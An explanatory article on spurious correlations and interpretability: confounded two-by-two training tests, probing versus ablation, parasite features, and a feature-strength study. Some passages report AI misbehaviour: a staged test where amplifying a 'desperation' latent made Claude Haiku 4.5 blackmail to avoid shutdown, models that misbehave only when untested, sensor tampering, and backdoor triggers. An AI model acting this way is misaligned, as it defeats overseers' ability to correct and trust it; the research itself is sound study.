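# Spurious correlations as a testbed for interpretability: experiments on which features language models rely on

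## Confounded training data and the two-by-two test

A confounded training set is one in which two properties always or nearly always occur together, so a model can predict the labels from either one. Suppose a trainer wants a classifier that separates computer code from ordinary prose. The trainer labels code X and prose Y, but happens to take all the code from Spanish sources, with Spanish comments and variable names, and all the prose from English ones. A model that has learned to recognise either code or Spanish will label every training passage correctly. More passages from the same sources will not reveal which rule the model has learned, because both rules give the correct labels for those too.

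To find out, the trainer needs passages on which the rules disagree. Crossing the two properties gives a grid of four cells:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | In training, labelled X | Missing from training. Code rule: Y. Language rule: X |
| **English** | Missing from training. Code rule: X. Language rule: Y | In training, labelled Y |

The two combinations missing from the training data, Spanish prose and English code, are the held-out cells. If the trained model labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, it is sorting by language. If it does the reverse, it is sorting code from prose.

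The test needs both held-out cells. A model that answers Y on Spanish prose may have learned the code rule, or it may have learned to answer X only for passages that are Spanish and contain code. That stricter rule also fits the training data perfectly, but it gives Y in both held-out cells. A looser rule, X for anything that is either Spanish or code, gives X in both. The model may also rely on length if the code passages are shorter than the prose, so a careful experimenter matches length and topic across the cells.

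An experimenter can train on Spanish code with English prose (the diagonal of the grid) or on English code with Spanish prose (the antidiagonal).

Let *a* = 1 for code, *b* = 1 for Spanish and *y* = 1 for the label X. Every training example has *a* = *b* = *y*, so the rules *y* = *a* and *y* = *b* both make zero errors. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, so it cannot distinguish between the two rules by their errors here. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds. Which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias, its prior tendency towards some rules over others.

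### Models, probes and log-odds

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large quantities of text to predict missing or upcoming words. As it processes a passage, it computes long vectors of numbers called activations. Researchers turn such a model into a classifier in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model's weights on labelled examples until the model itself outputs X or Y. In probing, they leave the model unchanged, record its activations, and train a small separate classifier on them, usually a linear one, called a probe. The two methods can learn different rules from the same confounded passages.

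A classifier usually gives a probability *p* for X. Researchers often convert it to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Zero nats is a probability of 50%, two nats is 88% (odds of about 7.4 to 1), and minus two nats is 12%. Log-odds are convenient for scoring how firmly a classifier follows one rule because they clearly separate confident answers whose probabilities are all just below 100%.

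In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, "feature" often means a unit inside the model, such as a direction in its activations. In work on shortcuts, it means a property that an input has or lacks, such as being in Spanish, and the word has only this meaning from here on. The intended feature is the one the trainer wants the model to use, and the shortcut is the correlated feature it may use instead. A model encodes a feature if a probe can predict the feature from the model's activations. It relies on the feature if changing that feature in the input, with the rest fixed, changes the output. A model may encode the language of a passage without relying on it to answer.

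### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or a third factor rather than a causal link. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) defines the term more precisely for text: a correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if the feature is informative and the label is invariant to it. A feature is informative if the probability of a label depends on whether the feature is present. The label is invariant to the feature if editing only that feature, in any text, leaves the correct label unchanged.

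Eisenstein's example is a set of restaurant reviews, each about pizza or sushi and each positive or negative. In a simplified version, positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. A pizza review is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2. At α = 0, the dish does not help predict the sentiment. At α = 0.8, 90% of pizza reviews are positive, though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" does not make the sentence any less positive. At α = 1, all pizza reviews are positive and all sushi reviews are negative, so the reviews form a confounded training set.

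The value of α depends on who wrote the reviews, and it could change sign among other reviewers. The link between "amazing" and praise is far more stable, since it would break only if the word changed its meaning. Instability is central to what "spurious" means in machine learning. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain that such correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when the distribution of real-world data shifts.

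In 2021, Matt Gardner and colleagues argued that in language tasks every simple correlation between a single input feature, such as a word, and a label is spurious, because context can reverse what any word contributes. Eisenstein replies that a purely statistical test based on this idea flags too many words and also misses words that matter. "Delicious" will correlate with praise unless negated and plain sentences are exactly balanced in the data, so nearly every word fails the test. In perfectly balanced data, "delicious" would show no correlation with the label, even though swapping it for "disappointing" would still flip the label. Eisenstein concludes that telling harmful correlations from the rest requires knowledge of the task.

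That knowledge includes what the trainer wants the model to learn. A trainer who wanted a language identifier could use the same Spanish code and English prose, with the same labels, and would regard the presence of code as the shortcut. Eisenstein's definition depends on intent because someone has to decide whether the correct label for Spanish prose is X or Y. Bell and Wang found that very few of the machine-learning papers they reviewed relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because it does social harm. A correlation can be objectionable on one of these grounds but not another. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that used the metal token radiology technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray. A physician would never diagnose from the token,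 but it might continue to predict pneumonia well within a single hospital.

### Backdoors, label noise and wrong goals

Backdoors are one of several training problems that resemble this one. A backdoor is a trigger, perhaps a rare string, that an attacker inserts into the training data to control the finished model. *LoRA Users Beware* (2025), a paper on a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, describes both accidental and deliberate cases. Leftover markup or templated prompts can correlate with a label by chance, and an attacker can insert the same kind of token on purpose. Backdoored data usually also include many ordinary examples, so the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, whereas in a fully confounded set the intended feature never appears without the shortcut.

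Every label in the code example is correct, so the problem is not label noise, where some labels are wrong. The trainer needs different passages, because rechecking the labels would change nothing.

Goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns the wrong goal, is closer. The model acts in an environment, and its training is compatible with more than one goal. If trainers reward a model for breaking into computer systems on instruction, but give that instruction only during security exercises, the model may learn to break in whenever a situation looks like an exercise. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, an essay about models trained on human preferences, treats goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning and spurious correlations as names for the same sort of problem, in which features that correlated with good behaviour in training stop doing so in deployment.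 The reasoning about the cells missing from the two-by-two table is the same, but a goal has to be inferred from the model's behaviour, whereas a classifier's rule can be read from a single answer.

### The lexical-overlap heuristic

Researchers first found shortcuts as defects in existing datasets. A well-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge." A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The word-matching rule gives the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge."

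McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, called this the lexical overlap heuristic and looked for it in models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. They counted 2,158 pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, a confound of about 89%. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the heuristic, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could handle those pairs by learning another crude rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

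McCoy and colleagues then used templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 test pairs on which the overlap rule and two narrower variants of it give the right answer half the time. They tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model of the day, which scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. The models were almost always right on pairs where the rules gave the right answer, but on the other pairs their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object. People also found the sentences somewhat hard, but crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, scoring 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others.

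HANS covers only part of the two-by-two grid, because all its pairs have full word overlap. It shows that overlap is enough to make models answer "entailment", but not what they do without it. Full overlap is also rare in MNLI, at roughly 0.6% of the training pairs, which makes this a messier confound than the one in the code example. Later work confirmed that the training data do little to determine how a model treats overlap. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen compared BERT models with similar MNLI scores and found that accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%.

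To counter the heuristic, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, after which most of the models did very well on HANS. Without a measure like this, the heuristic persists in much newer models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored above 90% on MNLI and about 99% on the entailed HANS pairs, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailed pairs. The failure is not inevitable, however, since GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS as a whole with no examples and no fine-tuning in Min, Yang and Wein's *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025). GPT-4o is also a different model, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning on MNLI causes the failure.

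Recent work on finding and repairing shortcuts has become more careful about what counts as evidence. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) observe in *UNMASK* that this correlation does not establish that a model trained on the data uses the word. Their automated system proposes patterns and keeps those that correlate with a label. It then edits each pattern out of real examples while preserving the meaning, and measures whether the model's prediction changes. Of ten correlated patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a closely related model, relied on six. In a sentiment task, the system found correlated patterns but none that the model relied on.

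### Planting the confound on purpose

Someone trying to fix a model has to search for unplanned shortcuts in data that may contain dozens of them. An experimenter who plants the confound chooses the two features, leaves two cells of the two-by-two table empty in the training data, and can list the possible outcomes before training starts. The aim is then to measure which feature the trained model relies on, rather than to fix the model.

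In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this early on for language models. They paired four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" somewhere before "a". They first trained models on each feature alone to check that the models could learn it. Then they trained on the ambiguous sentences and tested on sentences where the two features conflict, built from different templates so that memorised patterns would not help. The score runs from 1 for a model that always follows the grammatical feature to −1 for one that always follows the surface feature. Models pretrained on little text could learn the grammatical features but still tended to follow the surface ones. A version of RoBERTa pretrained on about 30 billion words followed the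 grammatical features fairly regularly.

The same design works without training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tests GPT-3 models on prompts containing a few labelled examples, in which two features predict the labels equally well. The models were strongly biased towards sentiment over shallow cues such as punctuation.

Gao and colleagues applied the idea to arithmetic. Each of their 200 training examples gives two numbers, *y* − 2 and *y* + 2, with the answer *y*, so "add two to the first number" and "subtract two from the second" are both always right. For the inputs 17 and 5, the rules give 19 and 3. On test items where the rules disagree like this, Llama 3.1 8B after ordinary fine-tuning agreed with the first-number rule 65.3% of the time and with the second-number rule 34.7% of the time. The model had learned to add or subtract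 two, but the training data did not determine which number to start from.

Researchers seldom have an independent record of why a commercial chatbot gave some answer, so explanations of that answer are hard to check. With a planted confound, there are few candidate reasons, and the model's answers in the held-out cells show which of them it acts on. The experimenter can withhold those cells, use an interpretability tool to identify the feature the model relies on, and score the result as right or wrong.

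## Do features matter only through their effect on behaviour?

Scoring an interpretability tool against the held-out cells assumes that a model's answers settle which features matter. Whether that is the right standard depends on what we mean by "matter". It could mean that the model encodes the feature, that it uses the feature to compute an output, or that training on certain data makes it rely on the feature. People often conflate these claims.

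### Encoded, used and relied on

Take an ordinary language model and the feature of being in Spanish. Each claim about that feature needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model encodes the feature | A probe predicts the language from the model's activations |
| The model uses the feature to compute an output | The output changes when an experimenter removes or replaces the information about language inside the model |
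| Training on given data makes the model rely on the feature | After training, the model sorts by language in the held-out cells |

Altering a model's internal state is called an intervention, and switching part of that state off is called an ablation. The language model almost certainly uses the language of a passage to predict its next word, because Spanish sentences usually continue in Spanish. After training on Spanish code and English prose, it might still label passages by whether they contain code.

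Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode features that their task doesn't require. They started from MNLI, the sentence pairs on which McCoy and colleagues' models had learned to match words, and kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained networks that turn each sentence into a single vector, some on these pairs and some on an equal number of ordinary ones, and then trained probes to tell past from present tense using the vectors. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%.

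Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 61–64%, which is still above chance. Whether tense had varied in training again made little difference.

They also built an artificial task in which a network judges whether two strings begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In one version they inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. In another they inserted it exactly when the two strings matched, which made *c* a perfect shortcut. A probe could detect *c* well above chance in both versions, so a good probe score can't distinguish a feature that is pure noise from one that could settle every answer. Smaller networks encoded the irrelevant letter less reliably, which suggests that models hold information they do not need partly because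 they have spare capacity.

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a feature by removing the information about it and observing how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a feature, removed the components of the activations along the directions the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common value. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

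| Feature removed | Probe accuracy before removal (commonest value) | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

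BERT needs information about parts of speech to predict words. But when Elazar and colleagues removed information about where phrases start, BERT predicted words just as well, even though a probe could detect that information fairly accurately. Across the six features they studied, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with how much removing a feature hurt word prediction.

They ran a second control because removing one feature may also remove others that correlate with it. They gave BERT the correct value of the missing feature and retrained its output layer. This restored most or all of the lost accuracy for parts of speech, but for grammatical relations between words it restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so removing those relations had also removed other information. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find at one stage of the computation, so BERT may have used phrase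 boundaries at an earlier stage.

*The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, 2023) reports a similar gap in a study of subject-verb agreement in language models. Existing probing scores could not identify which words' representations held the information the model used.

The gap persists with newer models and tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents a model's activations with a few active units, called latents, out of many thousands. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used SAEs to look for latents that track a model's mistakes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice exam questions and sorted its answers by whether they were right and whether the model was confident. Comparing confident wrong answers with confident right ones, they found 255 latents that were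 more active on the wrong answers and showed no significant link to uncertainty.

They then switched off 137 of these error latents, one at a time. For 68% of them, accuracy barely changed, and the average change was −0.03%. Switching off a single latent that tracked uncertainty lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2%. In a second model, Gemma 2 9B, 42% of the 195 error latents they tested had no effect on accuracy.

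Patel and colleagues note that these latents may still do something in other tasks or under other interventions. If several latents carry the same signal, switching off any one of them will also have little visible effect. The category also depends heavily on the confidence cutoff. They had compared the most confident quarter of answers with the least confident quarter, and when they split the answers at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error latents stayed in the category. The experiment is good evidence that a latent can track something without visibly affecting the answer, but weaker evidence that any particular latent does nothing.

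### The argument from behaviour

If models encode a good deal that they never use, one response is to ignore whatever has no effect. Researchers who trained classifiers on confounded data in 2026 put this view cautiously: "In some sense", they wrote, "we care about features only insofar as they shape the behavior of models." Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. People want interpretability in order to predict and control what models do.
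2. A feature that alters no output on any input makes no difference to prediction or control.
3. So a feature's importance is its effect on behaviour.
4. Training on confounded data, and then testing in the held-out cells, measures that effect.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour. But they define interpretability more broadly, as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, and some of the work they describe has no engineering purpose. In 1991, for instance, Jeffrey Elman traced how the internal state of a small network changed as the network processed the successive words of a sentence. A linguist may want to know whether a network trained only to predict words comes to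 encode phrase boundaries, whatever the network does with them. Anyone who values understanding for its own sake can reject the opening premise, and no experiment will refute them, so the argument has to be about interpretability as a tool for building and checking models.

Behaviour matters a great deal in practice when the aim is to convince people that an AI system has dangerous aims. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that evidence from a model's internals alone will rarely persuade people to take expensive action. If a probe for deception gives a suspicious reading, a company is unlikely to withdraw its product unless people can also understand something bad that the product did. Internal evidence can still help investigators find an input that brings out the bad behaviour, although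 with enough searching they might be able to make any model look bad.

This claim is about what convinces people, and a reading of a model's internals may be correct even if it convinces nobody. Redwood Research acknowledges that people who accept internal evidence could act on it, for example by tightening precautions around a model they now distrust.

### Idle on which inputs?

The premise about idle features covers features that alter no output on any input, and no experimenter can try every input. Elazar and colleagues' results show that a feature can seem idle in one test but not in another. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and information about where phrases end was useless to it. When the researchers hid the word, removing the same information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%.

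*Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, gives a clearer case. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which, like an SAE, breaks a model's activations into latents. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, they found two latents that both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. But when they asked for the hex value of green, the code that web pages use for the colour, suppressing the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

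The two latents connect to different later latents. The one that was idle on the grass question feeds mainly into latents for writing hex codes, while the other feeds into latents for naming colours. To test whether such connections are informative in general, the team collected ten groups of three to five look-alike latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. The team asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to be that one, and scored the right latent's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last). A random order would average 0.5.

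| Information given for each latent | Average position of the right latent |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts, plus its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

Knowing when each latent is active was hardly better than guessing for predicting which one would change an answer. Knowing the connections helped, but the rankings were still far from perfect, and ten groups is a small sample.

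The team also tried several latents for desperation in a staged test in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part. Amplifying one of the latents led it to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. The latents' connections had suggested this difference, linking the effective one to acting on desperation and the others only to talking about it. An investigator who chose which latent to monitor by its label alone could easily have picked the wrong one.

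All this supports the argument for judging latents by what they do, but it also means that a latent can be called "idle" only with respect to the inputs tested so far.

The same premise treats prediction and control alike, but a feature can help to predict behaviour without affecting it, as a barometer helps to forecast a storm without causing it. A latent that is more active on wrong answers could help to flag likely errors even if switching it off changes nothing. Patel and colleagues came close to demonstrating this. They used three latents to predict when Llama would be wrong and let it skip doubtful questions, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on the 53% of questions it still answered. These latents tracked both error and uncertainty, and they had some effect on behaviour, since switching off a selected group of such latents changed Llama's answers somewhat. But the forecast depended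 only on their correlation with errors, which a latent with no effect on the answers could also have, so the premise is false for prediction.

A feature that has no effect on behaviour now may also acquire one through later training. Before confounded training, for example, nothing in the model connects Spanish with the label X. The model can then learn to label texts by their language, partly because it already encodes which language a text is in. Ravichander and colleagues point out that when another system reuses a model's representations, what they encode matters, however the information got there.

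A defender of the argument could count the behaviour of every model that someone might train from this one. Nearly any encoded feature would then matter under some course of training, and the argument would no longer help researchers decide which features to study.

### Classifiers that behave identically

Extending the claim about idle features to importance in general raises a problem, which the code example illustrates. Suppose one classifier has learned the code rule and another the language rule, so they agree on every training passage. Classifiers *C*₁ and *C*₂ are behaviourally identical on a collection of inputs *D* if *C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.

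The task is to work out which of the two classifiers will still be right outside *D* by examining their activations on inputs from *D*. In the hard version, the investigator has only the classification inputs in *D*. In a relaxed version, the investigator may also look at inputs on which the two disagree, without learning the correct labels. The features a classifier uses matter beyond the behaviour anyone has observed, because one of these classifiers will mislabel every page of Spanish prose it receives.

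The classifiers do behave differently on inputs that nobody has given them yet, such as a page of Spanish prose. This explains why the difference between them matters. If they agreed on every possible input, a user who cared only about their labels would have no reason to prefer either.

The reply is less useful to someone who must decide now which classifier to trust, because they may not be able to get the inputs that would show which features it relies on. For example, a hospital group's pneumonia X-rays might all come from hospital A and its healthy X-rays all from hospital B. A classifier trained on them may learn to tell the hospitals apart. To check, the group would need scans of healthy patients from A and pneumonia patients from B, which might require moving sick patients between hospitals.

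Sometimes the inputs that would distinguish two classifiers exist, but nobody can label them. One classifier might detect whether a statement is true, and another whether experts believe it. The two differ only where the experts are wrong, and the experts cannot tell which classifier is right in those cases. A harder case is a model that misbehaves only when it has firm evidence that nobody is testing it, because every test may contain something that reveals it as a test.

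In such cases, defining a feature's importance as its effect on behaviour does not give investigators a way to measure it. They have to find evidence inside the model or rely on assumptions about how training works. So even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to study features whose effects have not appeared.

This suggests when interpretability is worth the effort. If developers can readily produce a problem and recognise it in a model's outputs, ordinary training will probably fix it better than interpretability would. For example, people can spot flattery in transcripts, collect better replies and train on them. Interpretability is more likely to help when developers can't get the right data or nobody can judge the outputs. This is only a rule of thumb, though in one small experiment, SHIFT, researchers removed a shortcut from a classifier without using any examples that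 broke the correlation.

### The same output for different reasons

A single model can also reach the same output by different routes on different inputs. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) explores this using the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test takes a number *n*, picks a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*, and computes the remainder when *aⁿ* is divided by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of *a*.

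The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the test because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, or 561 − 1. A prime *n* meets the same condition trivially, since its only prime factor is *n* itself and *n* − 1 divides *n* − 1. The test gives the same output in both cases, but a Carmichael number passes because of a set of coincidences.

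ARC is concerned with AI systems that choose actions by predicting what sensors will show. Such a system may predict that a plan will lead to cameras showing smiling people, either because the people will be happy or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The two predictions can be identical and both accurate. This case is harder for the argument than the two classifiers, because the user cares about a difference that need not appear in the model's prediction. A defender would have to extend "behaviour" to include the consequences of acting on an output, but corrupted sensors hide those consequences.

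Looking inside the model may not settle the matter. ARC hoped that an efficient procedure can always tell sufficiently different mechanisms apart, and knew of no clear counterexample. But the essay gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

Some efficient tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The Rabin–Miller test, for example, also checks for square roots of 1 that could not exist modulo a prime. But people knew the Fermat test long before they found these better tests, and it gives no hint of how to find them. Training might likewise produce a good predictor without producing a way to tell its mechanisms apart. ARC adds that if no efficient procedure for recognising tampering exists, interpretability cannot supply one, because understanding the model in some other sense would still not tell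 anyone which mechanism was at work. Developers would then need another remedy. The essay considers protecting the sensors so well that corrupting them is harder than doing the intended task.

### What confounded training measures

Confounded training produces a classifier, and the held-out cells show what that classifier relies on. The claim that this measures a feature's effect on behaviour confuses the classifier with the original language model, which predicts text. The two are clearly separate when the classifier is a probe, because the language model never receives the probe's outputs. Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, so a feature may influence the labels because of the fine-tuning.

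If a fine-tuned model sorts the held-out cells by language, fine-tuning on those passages taught it to use language. When the original model continues a program, it may still rely on the difference between code and prose as much as on language, or more. For example, Elazar and colleagues found that BERT needs grammatical information to predict words, but after McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, it mostly ignored grammar when the words of two sentences matched.

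Confounded training therefore shows only which of two available features a model learns to base its labels on under a particular training procedure, which is less than the argument needs. This is still useful to anyone training a classifier on flawed data. To learn what the original model computes with, a researcher has to intervene on its activations, though interventions can mislead in other ways.

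### Interventions through spurious pathways

One family of interventions tests whether a network works like some simple algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the value of a suspected internal variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since the variable's location isn't known in advance, a search procedure looks for a direction in the activations that makes the copying work. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this search can succeed even when the network does not contain the variable.

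They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". They then add one artificial neuron that holds −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, but has no outgoing connections. The neuron cannot affect anything, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the old one.

Let *g* be the value of this neuron and *s* the position along the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose the experimenter copies the activations' component along *u* = (1, 1)/√2, the diagonal between the *g* and *s* axes, from a source sentence about a woman to a base sentence about a man. Both sentences have the same *s*. The source state minus the base state is (2, 0), whose component along *u* is √2, so copying adds √2 · *u* = (1, 1) to the base state. The neuron moves from −1 to 0, which has no effect,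 but *s* rises by 1. If that is enough to reach the plural side, the model continues "the man" with "are". The experimenter then appears to have found a variable through which gender controls the verb's number, although the model makes no such connection.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Restricting the search to simple directions doesn't reliably prevent this. A search that can stretch the activations as well as rotate them can amplify the push along *s* as much as necessary. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map always exists if the two groups of inputs are separated cleanly enough. They prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for rotations alone.

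Sutter and colleagues then produced the effect in real models. In Pythia 1B, a small language model, they searched for a rule by which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. English has no such rule, yet the search found directions with strong effects on the verb across the model's layers. Their addition example is more worrying because the suspected variable is plausible, which makes a false finding easier to believe. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and a published interpretability benchmark had included the hypothesis that models may hold this carry as an internal variable. Sutter and colleagues found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to contain it. If it does, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. At the best layer, such swaps worked well.

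They then deleted the two-dimensional part of the activations that the search had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.1%. Copying the supposed carry into the model had been enough to change its answer, but deleting it gave little sign that the model needs it. The small loss is strong evidence that Llama does not use this part of its state to add, though not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

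In the gender and addition cases, the direction in activation space that separated the inputs was orthogonal to the one that steered the output. For number agreement, which the model does perform, the two directions overlapped.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that a correct account of how a model works must predict what interventions do, but that an account can predict them and still be wrong. They suspect that SAEs and probes could mislead in the same way, for example if a probe for one feature happened to find a direction that steers an unrelated output.

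The held-out cells avoid this error because the experimenter changes only the passage and does not edit the activations directly. If a parasite leads a tool to report wrongly that a classifier sorts by language, the classifier's answers on Spanish prose and English code will contradict the report. However, the held-out cells cannot expose a mistaken account of how the original model predicts text.

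## Feature strength: scoring which of two features a classifier follows

When a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose sorts the held-out cells by language, it has followed language rather than code. This result does not show whether a classifier would follow either feature over a hedging tone. Testing every pair of features takes a lot of training, so it would help to have one score per feature that predicts which of any two a classifier will follow.

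In 2026, the researchers who made the remark above about features and behaviour introduced such a number, called feature strength. They calculated it from hundreds of two-by-two tests. A person designed the experiments and wrote up the results, and an automated research system developed at Redwood Research did part of the work. Nobody reviewed the code in detail.

### The features and the passages

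Language models, rather than the researchers, sorted the study's 37 two-valued features into five groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Surface and mechanical (4) | Source code, dense numbers, frequent negation, asides in parentheses |
| Style and voice (11) | Spanish or English, jargon, confidence or hedging, first person, addressing the reader, figurative language, emotional tone, formality, sentence complexity, passive voice, acronyms |
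| Discourse and structure (6) | Questions, instructions, storytelling, arguing for a position, specific names and examples, dates and times |
| Content and behaviour (7) | False claims, harmful advice, sycophancy, refusal, medical subject, a writer who mentions being an AI, a passing mention of one particular city |
| Triggers (9) | An ordinary word ("walnut"), an invented word ("vornetic"), a random string of characters, a fixed opening sentence, a fixed closing sentence, a signature line, an emoji, all capitals, leetspeak |

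Sycophancy here means going along with a user's mistaken claim. Leetspeak replaces the letters a, e, i, o and s with 4, 3, 1, 0 and 5. Leetspeak and capitals change the whole passage, while each of the other triggers appears in only one place.

Thirty-seven features form 666 pairs, and 663 of them gave a valid grid with all four cells. The researchers trained on both the diagonal and the antidiagonal of each grid, for a total of 1,326 contests.

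The passages for both labels drew on the same pool of everyday topics, such as how diet influences mood, so that the topic could not reveal the label. Some features needed special topics. For code and prose, every topic concerned programming, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. For medical subjects, each topic had a clinical version and an everyday one, such as reopening a blocked artery and reopening a clogged drain.

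Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, then wrote a passage on each topic with the required values of both features. For a few features, such as leetspeak and the random string, a short program made the change instead. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each feature separately to confirm that the passage belonged in its cell. The researchers matched passage lengths in the held-out cells but not in the training cells.

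### Three ways to train the classifier

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight language model with 1.7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers made three kinds of classifier from it:

- **Fine-tuned model.** The model reads a passage, followed by a statement that the passage belongs to category X or Y and a request for a single letter. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make the correct letter more likely.
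- **Passage probe.** A linear probe reads the activations of the unmodified model, averaged over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the passage. The model sees only the passage, without the question.
- **Answer-token probe.** A linear probe reads the unmodified model's activations at the last token of the full prompt, where the model is about to answer.

The prompt does not describe the categories, so a classifier can learn what X and Y stand for only from the labelled examples.

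### From answers to strengths

Take two features, A and B, and suppose that the training passages labelled X have both features while those labelled Y have neither. The held-out cells then contain passages with only A and passages with only B. Let ℓ be the log-odds of answering X in a cell. A classifier that follows A will answer X when only A is present and Y when only B is. The feature difference *D* is the average log-odds in favour of A's answer over the two cells:

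*D*(A, B) = ½ [ℓ(only A) − ℓ(only B)]

The minus sign is there because a classifier that follows A answers Y in the second cell, and the log-odds of Y are the log-odds of X with the sign reversed. *D* is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. When the experimenter trains on the antidiagonal, with the label X on passages that have only A, the held-out cells are the one with both features and the one with neither, so *D*(A, B) is ½ [ℓ(both) − ℓ(neither)].

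Anything that pushes the classifier towards the same letter in both held-out cells cancels out. For example, length cannot favour either feature when the passages in the two cells are equally long, even if the classifier has learned to use length.

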